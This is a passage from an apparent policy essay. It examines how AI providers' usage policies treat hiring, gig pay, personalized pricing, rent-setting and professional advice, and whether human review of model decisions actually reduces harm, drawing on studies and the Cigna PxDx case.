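Using different language models helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 models rate résumés, then simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. All the employers had the same job to fill, so some of those applicants were probably a poor fit. But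 the mistakes of more accurate models were more alike, so the problem may persist as models improve.

Part of the similarity between models comes from post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten open-weight models repeatedly choose between two job candidates, before and after this stage. At least nine of the ten models rejected a given candidate in 5.6% of cases before post-training and 17.3% afterwards. If each model had chosen independently at random, the figure would have been about 1%.

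Most of the increase in agreement probably reflects better judgment, because the post-trained models paid more attention to skills and experience. But their biases also became more alike. Of the older candidates, 20.1% were rejected by at least nine models, compared with 14.5% of the younger ones. Older applicants might have an age discrimination claim over this disparity, but younger applicants whom nearly every model rejects would usually have no claim.

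### Does a shared model leave more people without jobs?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that employers sharing a ranking doesn't necessarily leave more people without jobs. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the employers rank them the same way. One rejection doesn't have to lead to another either, because the runner-up at the first company may be the best remaining candidate at the next.

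This reply works well for a single round of hiring but is less reassuring over time. Suppose the same 100 people compete for the 90 jobs every year for a decade. If employers all kept using the same ranking, the same ten people would be out of work for all ten years, whereas independent errors that varied from year to year would leave each person out of work for about one year. The total is 100 years of unemployment either way, but ten years without a job probably harms someone far more than ten times as much as one year does.

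The reply also holds only if the number of jobs is fixed. Lenders don't have a fixed number of loans, so a shared credit model could leave more people without a loan. The same is true of an employer that hires everyone who meets its standard, as the recruitment firm in the Philippine experiment did.

Some applicants can even benefit when employers share a model. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues where each employer had one job, people who got jobs were more likely to get one they wanted when all the employers used the same model. Sending many applications also mattered less, which helps people who don't have time to send dozens. With a shared model, applying to 30 employers instead of one made a person about twice as likely to find a job, compared with seven times as likely when employers chose at random.

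Employers can lose from sharing an algorithm, though. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modeled two companies that each hire one person from the same pool, using either their own recruiters or a shared algorithm that is more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the company that hires second has to take the next name on a list that contains the algorithm's mistakes, whereas its own recruiter would have judged the candidates independently. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, both companies can have good reason to choose the algorithm and still end up with worse hires in total than if both had used recruiters. This applies when the algorithm is only modestly more accurate, since a nearly perfect one would still beat the recruiters.

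None of the policies described earlier limits how many employers can screen applicants with the same model. The human-review rules don't prevent repeated rejections, because a recruiter at one company can't see that nine others have already rejected the same person. The provider might be able to see it, but it has little commercial reason to turn customers away. Legal exposure explains this omission well, since most of the people affected can't sue. Borrowing from existing laws also explains it well, because the laws that providers seem to have copied mostly deal with one system or decision at a time.

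### Pay set by software

Uber's drivers in the UK used to know what share of each fare the company would keep, at first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023 Uber introduced "dynamic pricing" in London, under which the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary separately from trip to trip.

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) studied 1.5 million trips by 258 UK drivers who had used data protection law to get their records from Uber. After the change, Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%, which would cut a driver's pay on a £20 fare from £15 to £14.20. Passengers paid more, but most drivers earned less per hour after inflation and spent more time waiting for jobs.

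These drivers volunteered through an organization that campaigns for gig workers, so they may not be typical. The study also compares pay before and after the change, and other things, such as the number of drivers, could also have changed. An Uber spokesman has said that its share has been stable for many years. Still, this is much better evidence of financial loss than exists for tenant screening, which every provider with a list of domains restricts.

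Discrimination law does little to help if drivers of every race and sex lose equally, but labor law can help more. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld a ruling that Uber's drivers are workers entitled to the minimum wage, and that their working time includes waiting for a trip. Binns and colleagues report that Uber still doesn't pay for the waiting. In the US, gig companies usually classify drivers as independent contractors, which puts them outside federal minimum wage law. EU countries had until December 2, 2026, to adopt rules that require platforms to explain automated pay decisions and have people oversee them.

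Colorado's legislature passed a bill against using personal data to set individual wages and prices, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado HB 26-1210* (2026). The bill's original version, summarized in the Colorado General Assembly's *Prohibit Surveillance Price & Wage Setting* (2026), would have let workers and consumers sue for damages. A bill in the New York State Senate would prohibit "surveillance wages".

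Anthropic's list covers "setting or changing shifts, hours, or pay", so a platform that had Claude choose each driver's pay would probably need a qualified person to review every offer, which isn't realistic with thousands of trips an hour. The platform could instead have Claude write a pay formula and apply it automatically, which would probably fall under the exclusion for fixed rules. The policy may therefore protect one employee whose manager asks Claude about a raise more than it protects thousands of drivers whose pay depends on a formula.

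The same gap could affect ordinary employers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Move Algorithmic-Driven Pay and Scheduling Systems From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* describes payroll software that lowers pay through preset thresholds, edits to recorded hours and automatic deductions, all of which can follow fixed rules.

OpenAI and Google both list employment without mentioning pay. OpenAI's rule covers transactions that "materially affect" someone, which should include a worker's wages. But a platform could argue that losing 80 pence on one trip isn't material, even though a driver who loses it 2,000 times a year is £1,600 worse off.

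### Personalized prices

Retailers can use personal data, such as browsing history or location, to set each shopper's price. The harm from this is hard to measure. In December 2025 two advocacy groups, Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative, reported that the delivery company Instacart had run tests that showed shoppers different prices for the same groceries, sometimes 23% apart. Instacart said the tests hadn't used personal data, and it ended them.

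A price difference doesn't show that shoppers lost money overall. If half of them pay $1.10 for something that would otherwise cost everyone $1.00, and the other half pay 90 cents, the total loss is zero. Personalized prices could help poorer shoppers if those shoppers got the discounts. But a retailer that knows who urgently needs something, or who has no other shop nearby, can charge those people more.

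Several states have regulated personalized pricing without waiting for better measurements. New York has required retailers to disclose personalized algorithmic prices since November 2025. In June 2026, its legislature passed a bill banning prices based on data traceable to a person or device, according to Godoy's *New York passes bill banning prices based on personal data* (2026). The bill still allows loyalty discounts and discounts for groups such as seniors. Godoy reports that Maryland and Connecticut had already passed bans. *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey* (ABC7 New York, 2026) reports that New Jersey's governor signed one in July. That law covers groceries and applies to data from store cameras and sensors as well as online tracking, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026).

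OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't name consumer prices in their lists of restricted uses. Anthropic requires review when Claude sets a loan rate or an insurance premium, but not when it sets the price of milk. OpenAI's phrase "other consequential interests" might cover prices for essentials, but probably not an extra 40 cents for cereal.

The companies' privacy rules may matter more. OpenAI bans evaluating or classifying people by their social behavior or personal traits, and using a shopper's habits to guess how much they will tolerate looks a lot like that. The ban has no exception for human review. Anthropic and Google prohibit tracking people without their consent, though a retailer could try to get around this by asking for consent when customers open an account.

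Anthropic revised its policy in November 2026 but still didn't mention consumer prices, although several states had already acted on them. If providers base their lists of restricted uses on legislation, prices should appear in the next revision or two.

### Rent-setting software

The evidence of financial harm is stronger for rent-setting software. RealPage collected private data from competing landlords and used it to recommend rents. In a study of US apartment buildings, the economists Calder-Wang and Kim estimated that such software weakened competition and raised rents by about $25 a month per apartment, or $300 a year. The White House Council of Economic Advisers put the average cost at $70 a month in 2024. Both estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how landlords would otherwise compete.

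These losses don't depend on a tenant's race or sex, so antitrust law is more useful than discrimination law. The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, the company would admit no wrongdoing but would stop using competitors' recent private data to recommend rents. New York has banned landlords from using software to coordinate rents. California's law is more general. Since January 2026, it has prohibited using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm while coercing someone to adopt its recommended price (OnLabor, 2025).

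Anthropic's housing entry covers applications, evictions and foreclosures, but not rent levels. It also excludes business operations that don't involve a decision about a specific individual. Setting the rent for an empty apartment fits that exclusion because the future tenant is unknown. OpenAI lists housing in general, so its rule might apply, but a landlord could comply by having an employee approve each recommended rent, and tenants would still pay more.

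Neither legal exposure nor actual harm explains this omission well. Rent-setting software has probably cost tenants a lot, and it has exposed landlords and a software company to large lawsuits. Borrowing explains the omission better, because the rules on rent-setting are mainly antitrust rules, and the AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include rent levels. A provider could fairly answer that its ban on illegal activity already covers price-fixing, and that landlords have rarely needed a language model to set rents.

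### Advice that normally requires a license

The rules on professional advice restrict some uses with little recorded harm. OpenAI requires a licensed professional's involvement and forbids customers to imply that the AI has professional credentials. California has had a similar rule on credentials for health care AI since January 2026. Anthropic's review requirement covers tax and investment advice as well as legal and medical advice.

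US licensing law partly explains these rules, but Anthropic goes further than the law does:

| Activity | What US law generally requires | Does OpenAI's licensed-advice rule apply? | Does Anthropic require review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising someone on their legal case | A state law license | Yes | Yes |
| Diagnosing or treating a patient | A state medical or other health license | Yes | Yes |
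| Recommending investments to a particular client for pay | Registration with federal or state regulators, with some exceptions | Probably | Yes |
| Preparing someone's tax return for pay | No federal license; a few states have their own rules | Usually not | Yes |

Investment law, much like the policies, treats advice tailored to one person differently from general guidance. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the publisher of a genuine investment newsletter didn't have to register as an adviser, because the newsletter gave everyone the same advice. Similarly, Anthropic lets a customer's chatbot explain how investing works without review, but requires review when it recommends particular funds to a particular person.

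How licensing law applies to a chatbot is less clear, because states wrote these laws for people and disagree about what counts as practicing law. Regulators can also use consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000.

Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* also takes the view that providers are shifting liability to users. This view is more plausible for advice than for hiring, because someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice has an obvious reason to sue its maker.

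The companies' own products support this view to some extent. FindLaw noted after OpenAI's 2025 update that chatbots would still answer legal questions. OpenAI launched a health feature for ChatGPT in January 2026 and said that more than 230 million people a week were already asking it about health and wellness. If unreviewed answers were very dangerous, it would be odd to restrict them mainly in customers' products. But OpenAI can test and monitor its own chatbot, and it can't be sure that every customer will do the same.

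### How good is the advice?

The evidence on medical advice is mixed. In a randomized trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three language models, while others used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the models named one in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people without them. The model users often left out important details or overlooked a correct suggestion.

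The models, which included GPT-4o, are now well out of date, and newer ones may be better at asking follow-up questions. But even these results don't show that the models led people to make worse choices about seeking help than they otherwise would have. By the definition of harm used here, poor advice does little harm if people would have found equally poor advice elsewhere.

Models have done better when they advise professionals. OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, studied 39,849 patient visits in 2025. Clinicians with an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without one. The AI providers' policies allow this kind of use, but it doesn't help someone who can't get to a clinic.

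In law, the most visible problem is that AI invents cases. Stanford researchers found in 2024 that two companies' specialized legal research tools gave false or misleading answers to 17% to 33% of test questions. Courts have since dealt with hundreds of filings, many from licensed lawyers, that cite cases an AI made up. Today's models are far more capable, but a person without legal training still can't easily tell a real precedent from a fake one.

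### What people lose without advice

For many people, the alternative to an AI's advice is no advice at all. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the US, found in 2022 that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their serious civil legal problems. Requiring a lawyer to review every answer could make AI advice unaffordable for them too.

Suppose 1,000 tenants each have a valid defense against eviction worth $3,000, and none can afford a lawyer. Without help, 200 would use the defense. With a free AI tool, 600 would, but 50 tenants would get bad advice that costs them $2,000 each. A lawyer's review would prevent the bad advice but cost $150 per tenant, and half of them would give up on the tool.

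| | No review | Lawyer's review |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants who use the tool | 1,000 | 500 |
| Extra tenants who use their defense | 400 | 200 |
| Gain from those defenses | $1,200,000 | $600,000 |
| Loss from bad advice | $100,000 | $0 |
| Cost of review | $0 | $75,000 |
| Net benefit | $1,100,000 | $525,000 |

In this invented example, the review requirement costs tenants more than it saves them. It would be worth having only if bad advice cost each of the 50 tenants more than $13,500. Bad advice could cost that much if it led tenants to lose their homes, and in medicine a single mistake can kill someone. A sensible rule would therefore be stricter about advice on stopping a heart drug than about advice on contesting a late fee, but Anthropic's policy has the same review requirement for both.

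### Are the injuries just hard to see?

Doctors have documented some injuries. In 2025, they described a 60-year-old man who took sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT about replacing salt in his diet. He developed paranoia and hallucinations and spent three weeks in the hospital. Families have also sued AI companies over suicides, but those cases mostly concern chatbots that acted as companions or encouraged self-harm, which other parts of the policies cover.

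There may be more injuries than have been recorded. A tenant who drops a good defense because a chatbot told her it was hopeless may never find out that the chatbot was wrong. A patient who waits too long to see a doctor because of a chatbot's answer may not mention it, and the doctor may not ask. If ChatGPT's answers seriously harmed one in 100,000 of the people who ask it health questions each week, that would be 2,300 people a week, and hardly any of their cases would appear in a medical journal.

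The invented court cases suggest that this worry is reasonable. We know about them because judges and opposing lawyers check citations, whereas nobody routinely checks the advice that people follow at home. But the same lack of records also hides benefits, since a case where a chatbot persuades someone to go to the emergency room in time probably won't appear in a medical journal either.

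## Whether human review reduces harm

Most of the restrictions on using AI in hiring, lending, housing and benefits let an AI company's customer go ahead if a person reviews the model's output, so they protect people only as well as the reviewer does. Reviewers may catch mistakes before anyone gets hurt, or they may mostly approve what they are given, in which case the rule mainly makes them responsible for wrong decisions. Experiments mostly find that reviewers are worse at catching a model's mistakes than the rules assume, though they do better under some conditions. There is almost no public evidence on whether customers carry out the reviews at all.

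### How good a reviewer has to be

Suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer helps by correcting some of those 100, but does damage by overturning some of the 900 that were right:

*errors after review = 100 × (1 − share of wrong decisions caught) + 900 × share of correct decisions overturned*

| Correct decisions overturned | Errors left if reviewers catch 20% | Errors left if reviewers catch 80% |
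|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 |
| 2% | 98 | 38 |
| 10% | 170 | 110 |

If 100 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, reviewers who catch 20% of the mistakes and overturn 2% of the correct decisions leave 98 errors, so the employer has paid for 1,000 reviews to reduce errors by two. Even reviewers who catch 80% of the mistakes increase the number of errors if they overturn more than about 9% of the correct decisions.

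Reducing harm through human review gets harder as models improve. If a model makes only 10 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, reviewers who catch 80% of them add more mistakes than they fix if they overturn more than about 0.8% of the correct decisions. Reviewers also have less reason to stay alert when nearly every decision they see is correct.

However, some errors hurt people more than others. Anthropic's exemption for favorable decisions lets a benefits office review only its refusals. If all 1,000 decisions are refusals, then under the worst result in the table, 20 people get benefits they were owed and 90 get benefits they weren't. The office has made more errors in total, but applicants are better off unless it later asks for the money back. In hiring, errors in a candidate's favor matter more, because wrongly advancing one candidate often means turning away a better one.

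### Reviewers who follow a biased model

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct a hiring model's racial bias. They recruited 528 people online in the US and gave them up to four minutes to choose three of five candidates to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Hispanic or Asian. The fifth was clearly unqualified, so each participant had to favor one group or the other.

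Participants favored white candidates roughly half the time when they had no AI recommendations or balanced ones. When the simulated AI recommended only white candidates for a well-paid job, participants favored them about 90% of the time, and they favored non-white candidates just as strongly when it recommended only those. When the AI had a milder bias, based on how real language models had ranked résumés, participants' choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations.

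Doubting the AI wasn't enough to protect people from its influence. Some participants who rated its recommendations as poor still chose very differently than they did without AI. Taking a test of unconscious bias beforehand seemed to make stereotyped choices less common, but the individual comparisons weren't statistically significant.

These participants weren't professional recruiters, and nobody's job depended on their choices. The four-minute limit can't explain the bias by itself, because people who had the same limit but no AI showed no clear preference. But it may have made the participants who saw AI recommendations rely on them more.

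The experiment also shows why this kind of bias is hard to catch. All four qualified candidates deserved an interview, so no single shortlist was a mistake. A recruiter could approve 50 shortlists, each for sensible reasons, without noticing that the model always preferred the same group. Reading the model's explanations might not help, since Karvonen and Marks found that such explanations can sound neutral even when race has affected the decision.

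### Reviewers who overrule a fair one

Professionals may be more willing to disagree with a model, but that doesn't necessarily make the results fairer. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Members of the public first did timed sums and played a game that measured whether they would repay money. Each professional then chose whom to "hire" or "lend to" from 12 pairs of these people, and earned more if a chosen applicant had performed well.

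A third of the professionals had no AI, a third had a system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had one that used both and strongly favored men. The researchers told the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, though they didn't follow either very closely. When a system graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, so disagreeing with it usually didn't improve their decisions.

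The advice affected the results anyway. Professionals without AI favored women. Those with the fair system treated men and women about equally, while those with the discriminatory system favored men. The fair system didn't reduce bias by nationality, because people continued to act on their own preferences.

EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission's summary of the research, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. This is awkward for the EU because its AI Act relies partly on human oversight. The finding also suggests that choosing a fair model matters more than reviewing the decisions of an unfair one, at least for gender bias.

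### What earlier research found

Many governments required human review before they had evidence that it worked. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world:

- Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, so an agency could often comply by having someone approve the result.
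- Fourteen emphasized that staff were free to disagree with the algorithm.
- Seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement, but none of them defined it precisely.

Green found little support for any of these approaches. Police in London judged a live face-recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. US judges, by contrast, often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. So letting reviewers overrule an algorithm can add their own bias to the algorithm's.

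Green also argues that review requirements make agencies too comfortable with bad algorithms, and let agencies and vendors blame front-line staff for the results. Klyman similarly argues that providers shift responsibility to customers, but here it shifts further, from the customer to an employee. Anthropic's policy makes the reviewer responsible for the decision's accuracy, even though a junior caseworker probably can't choose the model, reduce the caseload or change the rules.

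Instead, Green would require agencies, before using an algorithm, to show that it is suitable and that people can oversee it effectively, and then to get public approval. This would be slow, but it would put the burden of proof on the agency that wants the system.

Green's evidence predates ChatGPT, but later research is mostly consistent with it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a research overview, similarly reports that people both over-rely and under-rely on AI and sometimes introduce errors into correct outputs.

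If that pattern holds, human review should help most where models are weak and help less as models improve. The usage policies don't make this distinction. Anthropic requires the same review whether Claude does a task better than most professionals or does it badly.

### Where review has worked

Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caught many of an algorithm's mistakes. They use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in 2020 that a technical fault had been producing some wrong scores, and that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. The staff hadn't been told about the fault, but they had heard the allegations and could look up the family's records, so they had reason to doubt a score that didn't fit that information.

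AI can also help reviewers check documents more accurately. When someone doesn't respond to a debt lawsuit, a court can rule for the debt collector by default, and a reviewer may be the only person who checks whether the collector's papers support the claim. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that helps with these checks and cites the relevant passages. Reviewers with the tool made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed and 48% fewer about the debtor's address than reviewers without it. Most checks also took them 24% to 34% less time.

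Those figures compare assisted and unassisted people, so they don't show how often reviewers caught the AI's mistakes. But the setup is promising because a reviewer can follow a citation and see whether the number is there, which isn't possible with a claim like "this candidate seems reliable."

Michigan's experience with MiDAS is harder to interpret. The state reversed a smaller share of the fraud findings when staff had been involved. The staff may have prevented some false accusations, or they may have handled different kinds of cases. Either way, many of the findings they were involved in were still wrong.

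Review can also fail because the wrong cases reach the reviewer. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) makes this point about public services, where an agency might send reviewers only the outputs that a system marks as uncertain. If the system is confident in a wrong output, even a competent reviewer never sees the mistake. The study tested one model on one task and didn't observe any reviewers, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

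*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a combined system for food stamps in which AI flags likely payment errors for staff to correct, and unflagged cases can still get an ordinary review. That review may catch errors the AI misses, but nobody rechecks a flagged case that staff fail to correct. An agency using such a system would therefore need to check its reviewers' work as well as the AI's.

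### Cigna's bulk denials

The best-known example of nominal review involves doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system called PxDx, which compares the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the pairing isn't on Cigna's list, the claim goes to a company doctor for denial. According to internal documents, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

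Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, got a $350 bill for a vitamin D test that his doctor had ordered because he had bone pain. The denial letter carried the signature of a Cigna medical director who had denied about 60,000 claims in one month. The test had found a deficiency, but Cigna rejected his first appeal because he had no previous record of a deficiency. An outside reviewer who read his medical records sided with him seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

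Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. It also sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled.

Cigna says ProPublica's report was full of factual errors. According to Cigna, PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and applies only after the patient has received care. It automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and its denials make up less than 1% of all Cigna's claims. Doctors in Cigna's network shouldn't bill patients for these denials, and they can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. Cigna told Becker's, in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, that its medical directors do review the mismatched claims individually and receive at most 50 at a time.

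Some of this is compatible with ProPublica's figures. If 94% of claims were also paid in those two months, 300,000 denials would mean that PxDx had checked about 5 million claims, so even a low denial rate could affect many people. The main dispute is about what the doctors did.

The courts haven't resolved the lawsuit over Cigna's PxDx. A federal judge in California let some claims proceed because Cigna's own terms required a doctor to assess whether care was necessary, Courthouse News reports. Three of the six plaintiffs still had claims after that ruling, according to the *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025). In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". According to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), by August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the two sides were coordinating witness interviews with a similar case in Connecticut.

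An insurer could use the same sign-off process with a language model, so it doesn't matter much here whether PxDx counts as AI. Signing off on 300,000 denials takes doctors 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each, or about 75 doctors working full time for two months.

The cost of human review can protect patients even if the doctors aren't very good at catching mistakes. Former executives told ProPublica that a normal denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it had been cheaper for Cigna to pay many small claims than to review them. Bulk sign-off removed that obstacle to denying them. Under Robodebt, the government likewise pursued far more people once officials stopped checking each case. A review requirement therefore limits how many people an organization can afford to turn down, but only if someone actually reviews each case.

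### What makes review more than nominal

The experiments and the Cigna case suggest that whether human review reduces harm depends on five conditions. Anthropic's policy, the most detailed of those described earlier, clearly requires only one of them.

| Condition | Evidence | Does Anthropic require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Cigna's doctors reportedly averaged 1.2 seconds a case | Only by implication, since review must be meaningful |
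| Independent information | Allegheny's staff knew the allegations; Cigna's doctors reportedly didn't open patients' files | Only by implication |
| Authority to disagree | Reviewers can't correct anything without it, but judges who had it often made worse decisions | Yes |
| Feedback | The professionals in the European study complained that they couldn't learn whether decisions had been right | No |
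| A manageable caseload | Cigna's scorecards counted how many cases each doctor had cleared | No |

Authority is the easiest of these to put in a contract but probably the least useful by itself. The professionals in the European study had complete authority, but when researchers interviewed some of them afterwards, they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair. A recruiter whose manager wants a vacancy filled by Friday may be just as reluctant to disagree with a ranking.

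A single time limit wouldn't suit every decision, since a mortgage takes longer to check than a shift change. But a provider could require customers to measure how well their reviewers perform. An employer could secretly add 50 applications with recommendations known to be wrong to each batch of 1,000 and count how many the reviewers correct. If they correct only 10, the catch rate is 20%, which shows the employer there is a problem. The employer could also add correct recommendations and count how many the reviewers overturn. None of the policies described earlier specifically calls for these tests.

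This weakens the harm explanation, because a provider that relied on review to prevent harm would want to know whether it worked. But providers may also have avoided stricter rules because customers would object or the rules would be hard to enforce.

### Whether providers enforce the rule

According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts for violating its terms between July and December 2025. Users filed about 52,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed about 1,700 bans, or 3% of those appealed. The report doesn't break the bans down by reason, and some bans were for violations such as using Claude from an unsupported country. So nobody outside the company can tell whether any of the banned accounts belonged to an employer that rejected applicants without human review.

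The report does give a separate figure for child safety, the 5,005 pieces of content Anthropic sent to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation reports. It also links to accounts of how the company disrupted hacking and other malicious uses. OpenAI's public reports on misuse have likewise concentrated on areas such as scams, hacking and influence operations. No large provider seems to have published a count of customers it penalized over high-stakes decisions, or even a single example.

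A lack of public cases doesn't prove there was no enforcement, since a provider might warn a business customer privately and would have little reason to publicize the warning. But customers have less reason to spend money complying with a rule that nobody has visibly enforced.

### What a provider can see

A company that runs its own model can see customers' inputs and the model's outputs, unless it has agreed not to keep their data. If an employer submits 500 résumés and Claude recommends rejecting 480 of them, Anthropic could in principle detect that the employer is using Claude for hiring. But it can't see whether a recruiter then read the applications, because that happens in the employer's own software.

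AI agents may make some violations easier to spot. If the employer lets Claude send the rejection emails, the recommendation and the action can appear in the same session. A provider that saw 480 rejections go out within ten minutes would have good reason to ask who had reviewed them. But the employer might have reviewed the list before starting the agent.

Klyman warns that enforcing usage policies can also put private information at risk, because developers may have to monitor customers' interactions closely. To check on an employer, a provider might have to look through the résumés of thousands of applicants who never agreed to share them with an AI company.

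Intermediaries make enforcement even harder. A cloud company that distributes models from several developers would have to apply a different policy to each, and Klyman found little evidence in 2024 that distributors had built the tools to do this. When a hiring vendor builds a product on one of those models, the provider may not know which employers use it.

Developers of open-weight models usually see even less, because an employer can download the model, run it on its own computers and never contact the developer again. Twelve of the 30 developers in Klyman's survey released their main models with open weights. Licenses for these models may also be hard to enforce, because it isn't clear that copyright protects a model's weights, and a company that passes the model on may have no duty to enforce the restrictions against the next user.

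Klyman still expects many businesses to comply, since their lawyers don't want them to break a contract. This is probably the best argument that unenforced rules do some good. A bank's compliance department may insist on human review because the policy requires it, even if the provider would never find out. But the department will find it easier to require that someone sign off on each decision than to require that they review it well.

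So far, outsiders have learned about the quality of review mostly from journalists, public inquiries and lawsuits. Cigna's critics got its internal figures from leaked documents, and the plaintiffs are getting more through the courts. People who can't sue can't get information that way, so in areas with little legal exposure, review could be purely nominal for years without outsiders knowing.
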